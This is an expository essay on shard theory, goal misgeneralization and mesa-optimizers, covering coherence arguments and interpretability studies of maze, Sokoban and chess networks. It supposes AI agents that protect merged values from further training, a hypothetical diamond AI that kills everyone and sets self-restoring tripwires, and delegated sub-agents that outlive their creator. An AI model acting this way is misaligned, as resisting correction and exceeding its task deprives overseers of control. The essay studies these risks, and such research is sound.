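A subgoal becomes independent when it no longer needs the shard or plan that called for it. The robot has to store the subgoal somewhere that outlasts the original need, such as its parameters or a permanent file. Something other than a low battery must be able to activate the subgoal, and the planner must not be able to cancel it when the key is useless. A robot that met these conditions might still have only a persistent habit. To add a new level to the regress under the 2019 definition, it would also have to search for ways to get keys. It could then get them by methods that never came up in training.

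Training can produce the lasting target. If the cupboard was always locked in training, a robot with a *b* of 50 behaved exactly like one with a *b* of 0, so both earned the same rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set up a similar situation by training agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth picking up another key. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this delayed their reward and the extra keys were useless.

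*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same confusion using two reward functions, one for chests alone and one for both keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two lead to roughly the same behavior, except that an agent pursuing both keys and chests might collect its keys a little too early. In mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, that agent usually makes long detours for keys it can't use.

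These agents kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. Temporary subgoals don't explain this unless the agents planned badly. But the behavior doesn't require planning. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which keep no memory from one step to the next, and a habit of going to the nearest key might be enough to produce it. The experiment supports the claim that a means can become an end, but it doesn't show that the network runs a search dedicated to that end. Researchers would have to look inside the network to establish that.

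Training may favor such an attachment even when the data count against it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent saves computation by valuing a useful proxy directly, because it doesn't have to work out each time why the proxy helps. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

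The same trade-off applies to the key. Suppose the cupboard is open on one day in ten and the robot recharges once a day. A robot with a large *b* wastes 14 meters on each of those days, or 1.4 meters a day on average. If valuing keys directly saves computation worth more than 1.4 meters of travel, training should favor it. If the cupboard is open on half of all days, the average waste rises to 7 meters a day, and training is less likely to favor it. Agents should therefore come to directly value means that nearly always worked in training, and continue to treat unreliable ones as means.

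This also suggests a remedy, which is to include training cases where the means is useless. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in another game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and the agents had learned to run right. Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. But designers can do this only for the means they think of, and an agent that plans in a complicated environment may rely on thousands.

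Delegation is another way for a subgoal to become independent. A coding agent can start a second agent, give it part of a job, and then finish or crash while the second agent keeps working. The second agent also has habits from its own training, which the first agent didn't choose. In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Max Harms wrote that the process pursuing the main goal has to be able to stop and modify the processes that work for it, without having to supervise them constantly. He says pursuing money is fine until it undermines the purpose the money was for. These requirements are hard to meet together, because an agent that rarely checks on its helpers will be slow to notice when one is doing something pointless.

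The planner can also make a target permanent by itself if it infers what a shard is for and keeps the answer as a goal, as in Ruthenis's model. Turner's disagreement with Ruthenis matters most here, because the outcome depends on whether shards stay in charge of the planner. If they do, the inferred goal is only a tool, and they can drop it when it leads to plans they bid against. If the planner takes over, it can dismiss those bids as mistakes.

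### How much of the regress returns

Planning brings back the first level of the regress, the one between the training process and the trained system. An agent with a planner represents targets and can pursue them competently in situations that training never covered. So designers have to know which targets it will set in those situations, whether one shard sets them or hundreds do.

Planning alone doesn't bring back the levels below that. General-purpose search is an optimizer that takes its objective as an input, so it has no objective of its own that could differ from the caller's. A robot could split "battery full" into a hundred nested subgoals without having learned a hundred objectives. Errors in its world model could still ruin the plan, and the target could be badly chosen, for instance if it refers to the battery gauge and the robot can tamper with the gauge. But these are errors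 in the robot's beliefs and in the target its shards set. Subgoals that the planner keeps deriving from the same target don't each add an independent error, unlike the links in Barnett's game of telephone. The lower levels return only where training, delegation or the agent's own reasoning has turned a subgoal into an independent objective.

Because the search has no fixed objective, Ruthenis proposes to align an AI by giving the search one. Developers would train the AI until general-purpose search appears, then delete all its heuristics and accept the loss of knowledge. Next, they would find the concept of human values, or of accepting correction from people, in its world model and make that the permanent target of the search. This would deliberately turn a shard robot into a single-goal robot. It would also give up the tolerance for error that Turner hopes many values would provide, because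 nothing would be left to bid against a plan that served the wrong target.

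## Would many shards become one objective as capability grows?

Ruthenis wants developers to turn an agent with many shards into an agent with one goal. Many alignment researchers expect a capable agent to make this change on its own. If they are right, shard theory describes how an AI starts out, but the AI develops a single mesa-objective later, when it is more powerful and harder to correct.

An agent could have "one objective" in two senses. It could apply a single ranking of outcomes in every context, so that its choices are consistent. Or it could have such a ranking and also be unable to revise it. The blogger nostalgebraist calls the second kind of agent a wrapper-mind, because all of its thinking serves a goal that the thinking can't change. That goal can be complex, such as a fixed formula for weighing a thousand different goods.

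Nostalgebraist contrasts wrapper-minds with people, whose goals change as they grow up. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A wrapper-mind would keep the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever and pursue it with an adult's intelligence. It would push the world to extremes that almost nobody else wants, so nostalgebraist regards it as the common enemy of all other minds.

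Nostalgebraist also argues that wrapper-minds are avoidable, since humans and most trained networks are not wrapper-minds. AlphaZero's tree search does serve a fixed goal, but the program plays well even without the search. One reader agreed that human values don't work like a wrapper-mind's, but still expected people or AIs to build wrapper-minds eventually, because any other way of managing the universe would waste most of it. Humans and present-day networks are reasonable evidence about the minds that exist so far, but they can't settle what a much more capable agent would turn itself into or build.

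Researchers have suggested that an agent's shards might become one objective through competition, bargaining, deliberate merging by the planner, or reflection on their conflicts.

### Shards that avoid their rivals' contexts

Chan lists the claim that "agentic shards will seize power" among the main theses of shard theory. An agentic shard pursues a goal strategically in every context, while other shards are little more than reflexes. For example, a person's health shard might lead her to take a route home that avoids the candy shop. Her candy shard then stays inactive, so nothing reinforces it, while the health shard keeps getting stronger.

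Chan illustrates this with a toy model. Each shard produces a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into the probabilities that the agent follows each shard. If the health shard and the candy shard both have a logit of 1, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises the health shard's logit to 4, the agent follows the health shard 95% of the time and the candy shard 5% of the time, even though the candy shard's logit is still 1.

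The toy model uses the same logits everywhere, whereas a shard's strength is supposed to depend on context. The health shard's logit of 4 may come from when she was planning walks. If roadworks force her past the shop one day, the logits there might be 5 for candy and 2 for health, and the candy shard would control her choice with a probability of 95%. Avoiding the shop gives the health shard control over where she goes, but it doesn't remove the candy shard.

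Something else would have to weaken the candy shard. Chan mentions regularization, which penalizes a network for parameters it doesn't need. If each update shrank unused weights by 0.01%, a shard that went unreinforced for 20,000 updates would keep about 14% of its strength.

In an artificial network, these changes can happen only during training. Ruthenis points out in *Value Formation* that people's heuristics keep adapting to one another, but that those of a model with frozen weights don't. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release. Its shards would therefore have to compete during training, when developers choose most of the contexts and a shard has fewer chances to avoid its rivals. Chan expects agents to become more agentic as they become more coherent, but has no firm view on whether one shard becomes dominant or several merge.

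### Bargains between shards

Turner's own account of how shards merge is in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), an imaginary history of an AI that developers train to acquire diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and he counts the outcome as a success if the AI makes many diamonds, even if it kills everyone.

The AI in the story ends up with a strong diamond shard and weaker shards for power, reward, games and human approval. The diamond shard has subshards that conflict. One activates when a diamond is nearby and makes the AI go and look at it, so the AI may miss a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more diamonds somewhere else. If it acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby diamond afterwards, it would do better by both subshards. Turner thinks the shards would therefore agree on a more coherent policy, in what he calls a values handshake,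 and end up with a single utility function that is active in every context.

In that example, both subshards can be fully satisfied. Usually there is a trade-off. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the first shard and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 10, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 10 and 14, so the compromise wins. It still wins if the first shard has between 30% and 70% of the weight. Above 70%, the plan worth 10 to the first shard and 0 to the second wins.

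Adding up scores doesn't always protect both shards, even with equal weights. If the compromise were worth only 4 to each shard, its total of 8 would be lower than the total of 10 from either extreme. Both shards would do better by tossing a coin between the extremes, which is worth 5 to each on average. But a rule that only compares totals gives no reason to prefer the coin toss to handing everything to one shard.

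The totals also depend on the units each shard uses. If the first shard's scores were all ten times larger, the three original plans would total 100, 10 and 77, and the first shard's top-ranked plan would win, although neither shard's ranking of the plans had changed. Adding the scores therefore requires a rule for converting one shard's units into the other's.

A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 might seem to supply the missing structure. Suppose that the preferences of a group and of each of its members over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The members also have to agree on the probabilities, which should be easy for shards that share one world model.

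The theorem can't show that an agent made of shards will become coherent, because it assumes that the group already is. It also requires every member to have preferences over every gamble. The baby's reflex to grab a pouch in the middle of her visual field doesn't determine whether one pouch for certain is better than an even chance of three, or how good a plan for next Tuesday would be. Other parts of her mind could assign those scores, but then they would determine how much the reflex is worth.

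Even a sophisticated shard may be left out of the negotiation, because Turner's handshake involves only the shards that are active when it takes place. In his story, the AI has a subshard for winning games that is mainly active during games. If the AI works out its utility function at some other time, that function may not include winning.

The bargain between shards also has to hold when a change of context activates a different set. Turner's AI worries about an internal coup, in which a shard briefly in control rewrites the AI in its own favour. It therefore sets up tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift.

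Transparency might also help. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two programs that can read each other's code can still cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will. A theorem of logic guarantees that two such programs will find the proof. Shards in one mind could in principle be this transparent to one another, but a shard only as clever as a thermostat couldn't prove theorems about the others.

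### Compiling values into a goal

In Ruthenis's model, the planner does the merging, so the heuristics don't need to be able to negotiate. General-purpose search first infers a goal for each heuristic, then looks for more general goals that several of these seem to serve. Ruthenis calls this second step value compilation.

In his example, a boy from a wealthy family grows up liking expensive cars and silk pillows. As a man, he concludes that what he really values is status. He is then happy to trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. The new goal is about as strong as the two old ones combined, and he no longer values the cars and pillows for their own sake.

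Compilation can reverse the behaviour it started from. A woman who has always refused to kill may decide that her real objection is to people dying, and then be willing to kill a murderer to save his victims. Designers who had found her original heuristic safe would not have foreseen this.

Some goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, can't be merged because they are unrelated. When two goals conflict, the planner can weigh them by their strengths, suppress the weaker one, or take apart a goal it compiled earlier. In the last case, a smoker who cares about his health may realize that he smokes to relax and look cool, and buy an impressive fidget toy instead.

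The order of events matters too. Suppose someone likes looking at pictures of spiders, likes reading about them, and fears them when they come close, and these three feelings are equally strong. If she lives where spiders are rare, she may merge the first two feelings into a general fondness for spiders. When she moves to a country full of them, her fear has to compete with a value twice as strong, and she may suppress it or decide that she likes spiders from a distance. If she had met spiders from the start, she might have concluded only that they are interesting but unpleasant.

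Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect compilation:

- An agent whose target changes from moment to moment undoes its own work.
- Going through a long list of context-bound rules takes time.
- Training may reward merging directly, because only the combination of heuristics is a good guide to reward.
- General goals still apply in places where the familiar cues are missing.

The argument about time is the weakest, since a habit is quicker to follow than a list of rules or a general goal, so an agent that has to act fast should keep its habits. The argument about unfamiliar places is stronger, because the camper who worked out what her alarm was for could guard against predators even in places without crunching leaves.

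In a discussion with Ruthenis, one reader doubted that agents would go on to compile all their values into a single objective. Someone who values spending time with her family would not serve that value by first working for years to rank all possible family lives. An AI also doesn't need a formula for its values to delegate, because it can run exact copies of itself. Children who want to be kind and not to kill rarely give up those values when they later adopt a moral philosophy.

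Ruthenis replied that most people don't act on their philosophies, but that a superintelligence would, and could easily compile its values without mistakes. He concluded that shard theory explains only the middle stage between a collection of simple heuristics and a wrapper-mind. But in his own model, compilation may stop with several goals left, or a heuristic may block it, as when someone keeps her moral rules and accepts that her choices will be inconsistent.

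### What reflection does with a conflict

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, criticized Turner's diamond story in 2022. He wrote that what an AI's shards become when it reflects is "very sensitive to the ways it resolves internal conflicts". In one of his examples, most people could not bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency could decide to care about people she can't see as much as those in front of her, or to care about those in front of her as little as those she can't see.

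Suppose, with invented numbers, that her concern is worth 10 per person when she sees the victims and 1 when she doesn't, and that a plan would kill 100,000 people for a benefit worth 300,000. She would be consistent if she extended either reaction to everyone, but her decision would depend on which one. With the stronger reaction, the deaths count for a million and she rejects the plan, while with the weaker one they count for 100,000 and she accepts it.

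The strength of a feeling does not reliably predict whether it will survive reflection. Soares describes someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it, and points out that the unease may be what survives.

Turner agreed that this can happen but thought it less mysterious than Soares suggested. A strong feeling is some evidence that a value will last, but the shard behind it must also be active during reflection and in many contexts, and other powerful shards must not oppose it. The pleasure of mockery directly conflicts with kindness and empathy, so the shards for kindness and empathy may get rid of it. Shards for diamonds and for staples compete only for materials, which they could divide by using one comet for staples and another for diamonds.

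Turner argued that the AI in his story, with a dominant diamond shard, would reject any utility function that it expected to produce few diamonds. This is a good reply if the shard refers to diamonds and is in control during reflection. Soares doubted both conditions. He expected training to produce attachments to glittering things, to stones cut in certain ways and to being close to diamonds, along with unrelated goals such as understanding the world. An AI maximizing a utility function that satisfied all of these might fill the universe with something other than diamonds.

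Another reader thought that the shards most closely tied to reflection, such as those for doing science or gaining power, would have the most influence. The AI might treat its other shards as a person treats an urge to eat ice cream, which she has to plan around but doesn't count among her moral values. Yet another reader suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. Trainers could have the AI reflect on its values and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. They might succeed, but the reward could also teach the AI to reach conclusions that its trainers like.

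*Shard narcissism as delusion of unembededness* (2026), an essay on human psychology, gives a more ordinary example. A man who works long hours has wanted a long-term relationship for years but goes on only about one date a month. He also wants professional success and sex, and the dates serve his desire for sex better than his search for a partner. The essay suggests that there may be no fact about which preference is the real one, and that reflection could turn him into different coherent people depending on how he resolves the conflict. The case is invented, so it illustrates Soares's point but adds no evidence for it.

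### Paying for inconsistency

None of this explains why an agent would become coherent. The usual explanation is that incoherence leads to losses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. A money pump is a series of trades that exploits an agent whose preferences break such rules.

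A money pump for shards can use two contexts. Suppose a woman has a gym voucher. She prefers it to a bakery voucher when she is in front of her bathroom mirror, but outside the bakery her preference reverses, and each time she would pay a dollar to swap. A dealer offers her that swap at the bakery every noon and at her mirror every evening. After 30 days she has paid 60 dollars and has the same voucher as at the start.

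Changing preferences are not a fault in themselves. People who pay to replace a winter coat with a summer one are not being exploited, because they wear each coat while they have it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposes a test for such cases, which treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. If the woman can use her bakery voucher at noon, having it then is worth something, but if the vouchers are valid only at the end of the month, she has spent 60 dollars and gained nothing.

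Suppose the vouchers are valid only then, but she knows the dealer's schedule. If their last meeting is at the mirror, she can foresee that she will end up with the gym voucher whatever she does earlier, so she has no reason to pay for the bakery voucher. If their last meeting is at the bakery, she will pay a dollar there and nothing before. Foresight thus reduces her loss from 60 dollars to at most one.

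Gustafsson shows that foresight doesn't always protect an agent with cyclic preferences from losing money. He describes a professor who has contract A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean offers to leave him alone for a small payment. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B, and if he refuses that too, to exchange A for C. The professor knows he would accept C at the last step, so at the middle step he would take B instead. At the first step he is therefore choosing between B and paying to keep A. He pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

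Gustafsson's agents have the same preferences throughout, so his result doesn't directly apply to a woman whose preferences change with her surroundings. But the dealer can use a similar trick. The evening before a final meeting at the bakery, he offers to cancel it for a dollar. At her mirror, she wants to keep her gym voucher and expects that she would pay a dollar to give it up at the bakery, so she accepts. She has paid to keep a voucher she could have kept for free. The dieter who hides her biscuits similarly takes trouble to guard against what she will want later.

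She could also resolve to turn down the dealer at the bakery and then stick to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to act against what one prefers, all things considered, at the moment of choosing. He adds that if she escapes by changing her preferences to fit the plan, this only confirms that something was wrong with the original ones.

Whether resolutions work matters more for predicting what an AI will do than whether they are rational. If hers works, a single plan controls what she does in both contexts, and she avoids the pump by becoming a little more unified.

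However, an agent can stop losing money to inconsistent preferences without becoming fully coherent. Someone who keeps paying to swap vouchers could adopt a rule never to pay for a swap, which would end her losses and leave the rest of her preferences as changeable as before. An agent that loses a dollar a year to inconsistency has no reason to spend a thousand dollars' worth of computation on a complete ranking of outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that coherence arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence but don't imply that advanced AI must be coherent. The pressure should be strongest where an agent often loses something it cares about, and weak in situations it rarely meets.

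### Preferences with gaps

An agent might also avoid exploitation without ranking all its options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves that an agent is liable to follow a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He says that for about fifteen years, AI safety researchers have often claimed that such theorems exist. One reader thought he defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized such arguments, used the term for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of coherence.

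The disagreement matters most for completeness. Sami Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Adding a handful of hay to the bale would not give the mule a preference, as it would if the mule were indifferent. The mule might trade its bale for the water, and then the water for a slightly smaller bale. It had no preference against either trade, but it now has less hay than it started with.

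In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proposes a rule to prevent this. The agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, but never picks one that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. The mule would refuse the smaller bale because it used to have the larger one. Petersen proves that agents that follow the rule avoid such losses, even under uncertainty, if their preferences contain no cycles like the professor's.

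Shards could have an alternative to merging. Suppose an agent has two shards and prefers one plan to another only if it is better for at least one shard and worse for neither. The agent then has no preference among plans worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7) to the two shards, and may choose any of them. But it would never choose (6, 6) when (7, 7) is available. It can follow this rule without weights or an exchange rate between the shards, and neither shard has to give up its own standard.

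Planning ahead removes some of this freedom. If the agent faces the same three plans twice, choosing (10, 0) and then (0, 10) gives each shard 10 in total, while choosing the compromise twice gives each 14. An agent that follows Petersen's rule over both rounds therefore can't favour the first shard in one round and the second in the next. Over a long series of such choices, it will look more and more like an agent with fixed weights.

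Researchers call this worry trammelling. Petersen argues that it confuses what an agent does with what it prefers. Once the mule has started walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He also proves that if an agent can't foresee which choices it will face, its preferences don't become any more complete unless new options appear, and that any increase then can't exceed a bound set by the number of options the agent can't compare with one another. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". The objection has some force for anyone who wants an agent to stay flexible, since an agent that commits to one set of weights at the start acts as if it had one objective from then on.

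Gustafsson, who thinks money pumps do show that rational preferences are complete, would reject the rule for a different reason. His objection to a similar rule is that an option the agent has already given up is no longer relevant to its choice. But developers could build the rule into an agent whether or not rationality requires it, so Petersen's proof is enough to show that a capable agent doesn't have to rank everything.

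It doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. It also doesn't cover the woman with the vouchers, because Petersen assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, and hers reverse. For it to cover her, she would first have to regard the disagreement between her two contexts as a gap in her preferences and stop paying to settle it one way or the other.

Gaps in preferences also make coherence harder to test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that rational people can look irrational when they have to choose between options they can't compare. The paper makes this point about the human choices that developers use to train AI systems, but the point applies equally to an AI that has to tell a tester which of two outcomes it prefers.

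### How much shard theorists concede

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer. Turner replied that he expects a wide range of such agents to do so, but called this "a somewhat mild statement".

Turner gave the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds in different situations. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs while it works, so it ends up with fewer diamonds and less time to look after dogs. Given enough time and the ability to modify itself, it would stop undermining its own goals. To do this, the shards might adopt a utility function, but only as a tool for making decisions, and they would reject one if they could foresee that it led to something absurd, such as a universe full of tiny objects that barely qualify as dogs or diamonds.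 Turner also thought the agent would work on coherence mainly in the situations it expected to face and spend little computation on strange ones.

Wei Dai accepted that the shards would reject functions with foreseeably bad results, but he worried that they might not be clever enough to notice a bad function. He also worried that a function that suits the AI's shards might not suit people, unless the AI shares people's values in the same proportions. Finally, competition with other AIs could force an agent to unify its values before it knows how to do so safely, much as people find it hard to stop their own AI race.

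Turner's view of where such agents end up is fairly close to Ruthenis's, although they disagree about whether the shards or the planner decide the final values. His view is harder to reconcile with his enthusiasm for nostalgebraist's essay. Turner agreed that wrapper-minds are an enemy and thought them extremely unlikely ever to exist, yet his diamond AI ends up with a stable utility function that is active everywhere. He appears to use "wrapper-mind" more narrowly, to mean an agent that searches all possible plans for the one that a utility function scores highest. An agent could use a utility function to keep its values consistent without searching for inputs that produce abnormally high scores. But if it never revises the function, it still has the feature nostalgebraist objected to.

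Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, thinks shard theory has "a big hole in the middle". The theory starts with rules such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. Researchers already assumed that an AI would begin as a collection of crude heuristics and might end as a rational agent, and they wanted to know what happens in between. Kokotajlo thinks shard theory improves on earlier models but leaves the same question unanswered on a smaller scale, within the agent.

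This is close to the regress of nested objectives, since we would need to explain how each negotiating shard came to have its own goal. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, makes the related complaint that shard theorists have been so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He expects simple heuristics to combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts, as when ordinary concern for other people's welfare develops into a utilitarian outlook.

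Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He mentioned the baby's planning habits as a partial answer and said he had been writing out in code how an agent made of shards might reflect. He later explained he had burned out before getting past the introductory material and had turned to experiments, partly because he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards that depend on the situation.

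With the missing account, developers could estimate when an agent's values are likely to merge. While the shards still conflict, developers can keep training the agent, but its eventual objective doesn't exist yet, so they have to predict it from the shards and from how the agent resolves conflicts. Once the values have merged, the agent has a reason to protect them from further training, and in Turner's story the AI has already killed everyone by then.

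## What has been found inside trained networks?

The first test inspired by shard theory used a small network that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. Turner supervised the work, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with keys and chests, had trained the network by reinforcement learning. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead.

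### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to, which removes a little over a third of the errors. It used only three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the square where the routes diverge to the cheese in steps, and from that square to the cheese in a straight line.

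The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the walk was equally long. An agent that weighed the value of cheese against the length of the walk would have no reason to take straight-line distance into account, since cheese behind a wall can be two squares away but take thirty steps to reach. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, the same explanation Pope gave for the dieter and the biscuit.

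However, a single fixed ranking can also produce two destinations. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, subtracts 0.5 for each step, and starts 10 steps from the corner. Going to the corner is then worth 3. Fetching cheese 4 steps away is worth 8, so the agent fetches it, but fetching cheese 18 steps away is worth only 1, so the agent goes to the corner. If the agent estimated walking distance from straight-line distance, it would also reproduce the other finding.

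Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16 and laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers were where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their contents with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%, so the channels affect the move mostly through where they place the cheese.

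Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though some edits failed, just as the network doesn't always go to the cheese. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network better than any edit, so it must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers didn't find.

Researchers could also weaken the pull of the cheese by subtracting the difference between the network's internal activity with and without cheese. Adding a similar difference strengthened the pull of the corner. Doing both at once had both effects, with no sign of interference. This is good evidence for two separately adjustable influences.

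The maze experiments are weaker evidence about objectives. Subtracting the difference in activations between mazes with and without cheese often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. This suggests that the edits changed where the network detected cheese, not how much weight it gave to cheese. No one showed that the network compares routes before it moves. It could be a mesa-optimizer that has a single ranking of outcomes but estimates distance poorly, or it could have a pair of habits and do no search.

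### Plans for pushing boxes

Later work on game-playing networks has concentrated on search. Much of it uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

The networks in these studies follow a 2019 design with three layers that run three times before each move and keep a memory between moves. They learn from reward alone, without being given a model of the game. An early study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found internal activity that predicted such a network's moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

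Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Their predictions were far better than those of probes trained on the board alone.

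The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network abandoned some that turned out to be blocked. The network's plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five moves at the start. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the network began to benefit from such pauses.

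Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, then added activity to the network's memory that, according to the probes, represented avoiding the short route and taking the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of trials and pushed the box along the longer route in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The random results varied enormously for walking, so the box trials are the cleaner comparison.

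Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. Of its 96 memory channels, 59 hold plans. One of these, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
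2. Its weights extend each marked path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other.

Erasing the information that the 59 plan channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

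Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Their case for search is strong, because the network builds alternative courses of action and selects among them before it moves. The objective is harder to find. The activity that represents a path also serves as its score, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. Nobody has found a separate part of the network that represents what a good outcome is and that researchers could replace with a different one.

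The network prefers short routes. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, so an objective that matched the reward would give long routes lower scores, but the path activity doesn't reflect length. Short routes usually win because they are finished sooner. If paths grew by two squares per run of the network, a route of 6 squares would connect box and target after three runs and one of 14 squares after seven, by which time the short route would have suppressed the long one. The researchers used this effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent therefore behaves as if it minded long routes, but this "value" comes from the timing of the search, not from anything the search uses to evaluate routes.

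It is also unclear whether the objective would stay the same in other contexts. Bush and colleagues tried levels with additional boxes and targets, and levels in which walls appeared and disappeared, and the network kept planning routes from boxes to targets. But Sokoban rewards only moving boxes onto targets, so an agent with one fixed objective would behave the same way as an agent with a single shard that is active in every Sokoban level.

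### A winning move that the network doesn't play

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally uses a separate search program to explore moves with the help of its network, but the network alone plays well, choosing a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that this single pass contains some search-like computation. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with that activity on the squares where future moves would land also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more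 than one line, though the way it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each of the chess network's 15 layers into the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer had already found the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the last layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved and that passed the same difficulty tests.

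The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The network's attention heads move information between squares, and one of them carries information about the player's move after next back to the current move. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this one link affected the winning move more than cutting the head's 4,095 other links together.

The network usually replaced the winning move with a cautious one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead of a forcing one. The last layers gave increasing weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the network's activity to give those threats less weight, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 more, at the loss of 129 it had previously solved.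 Shifting the activity in random directions helped much less.

Of all these results, this one looks most like shard theory. A planner produces a move, but a habit of caution that served well in ordinary games overrides it. The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. So Leela does separately represent something like an objective, which keeps the same meaning in every position but doesn't control the choice of move.

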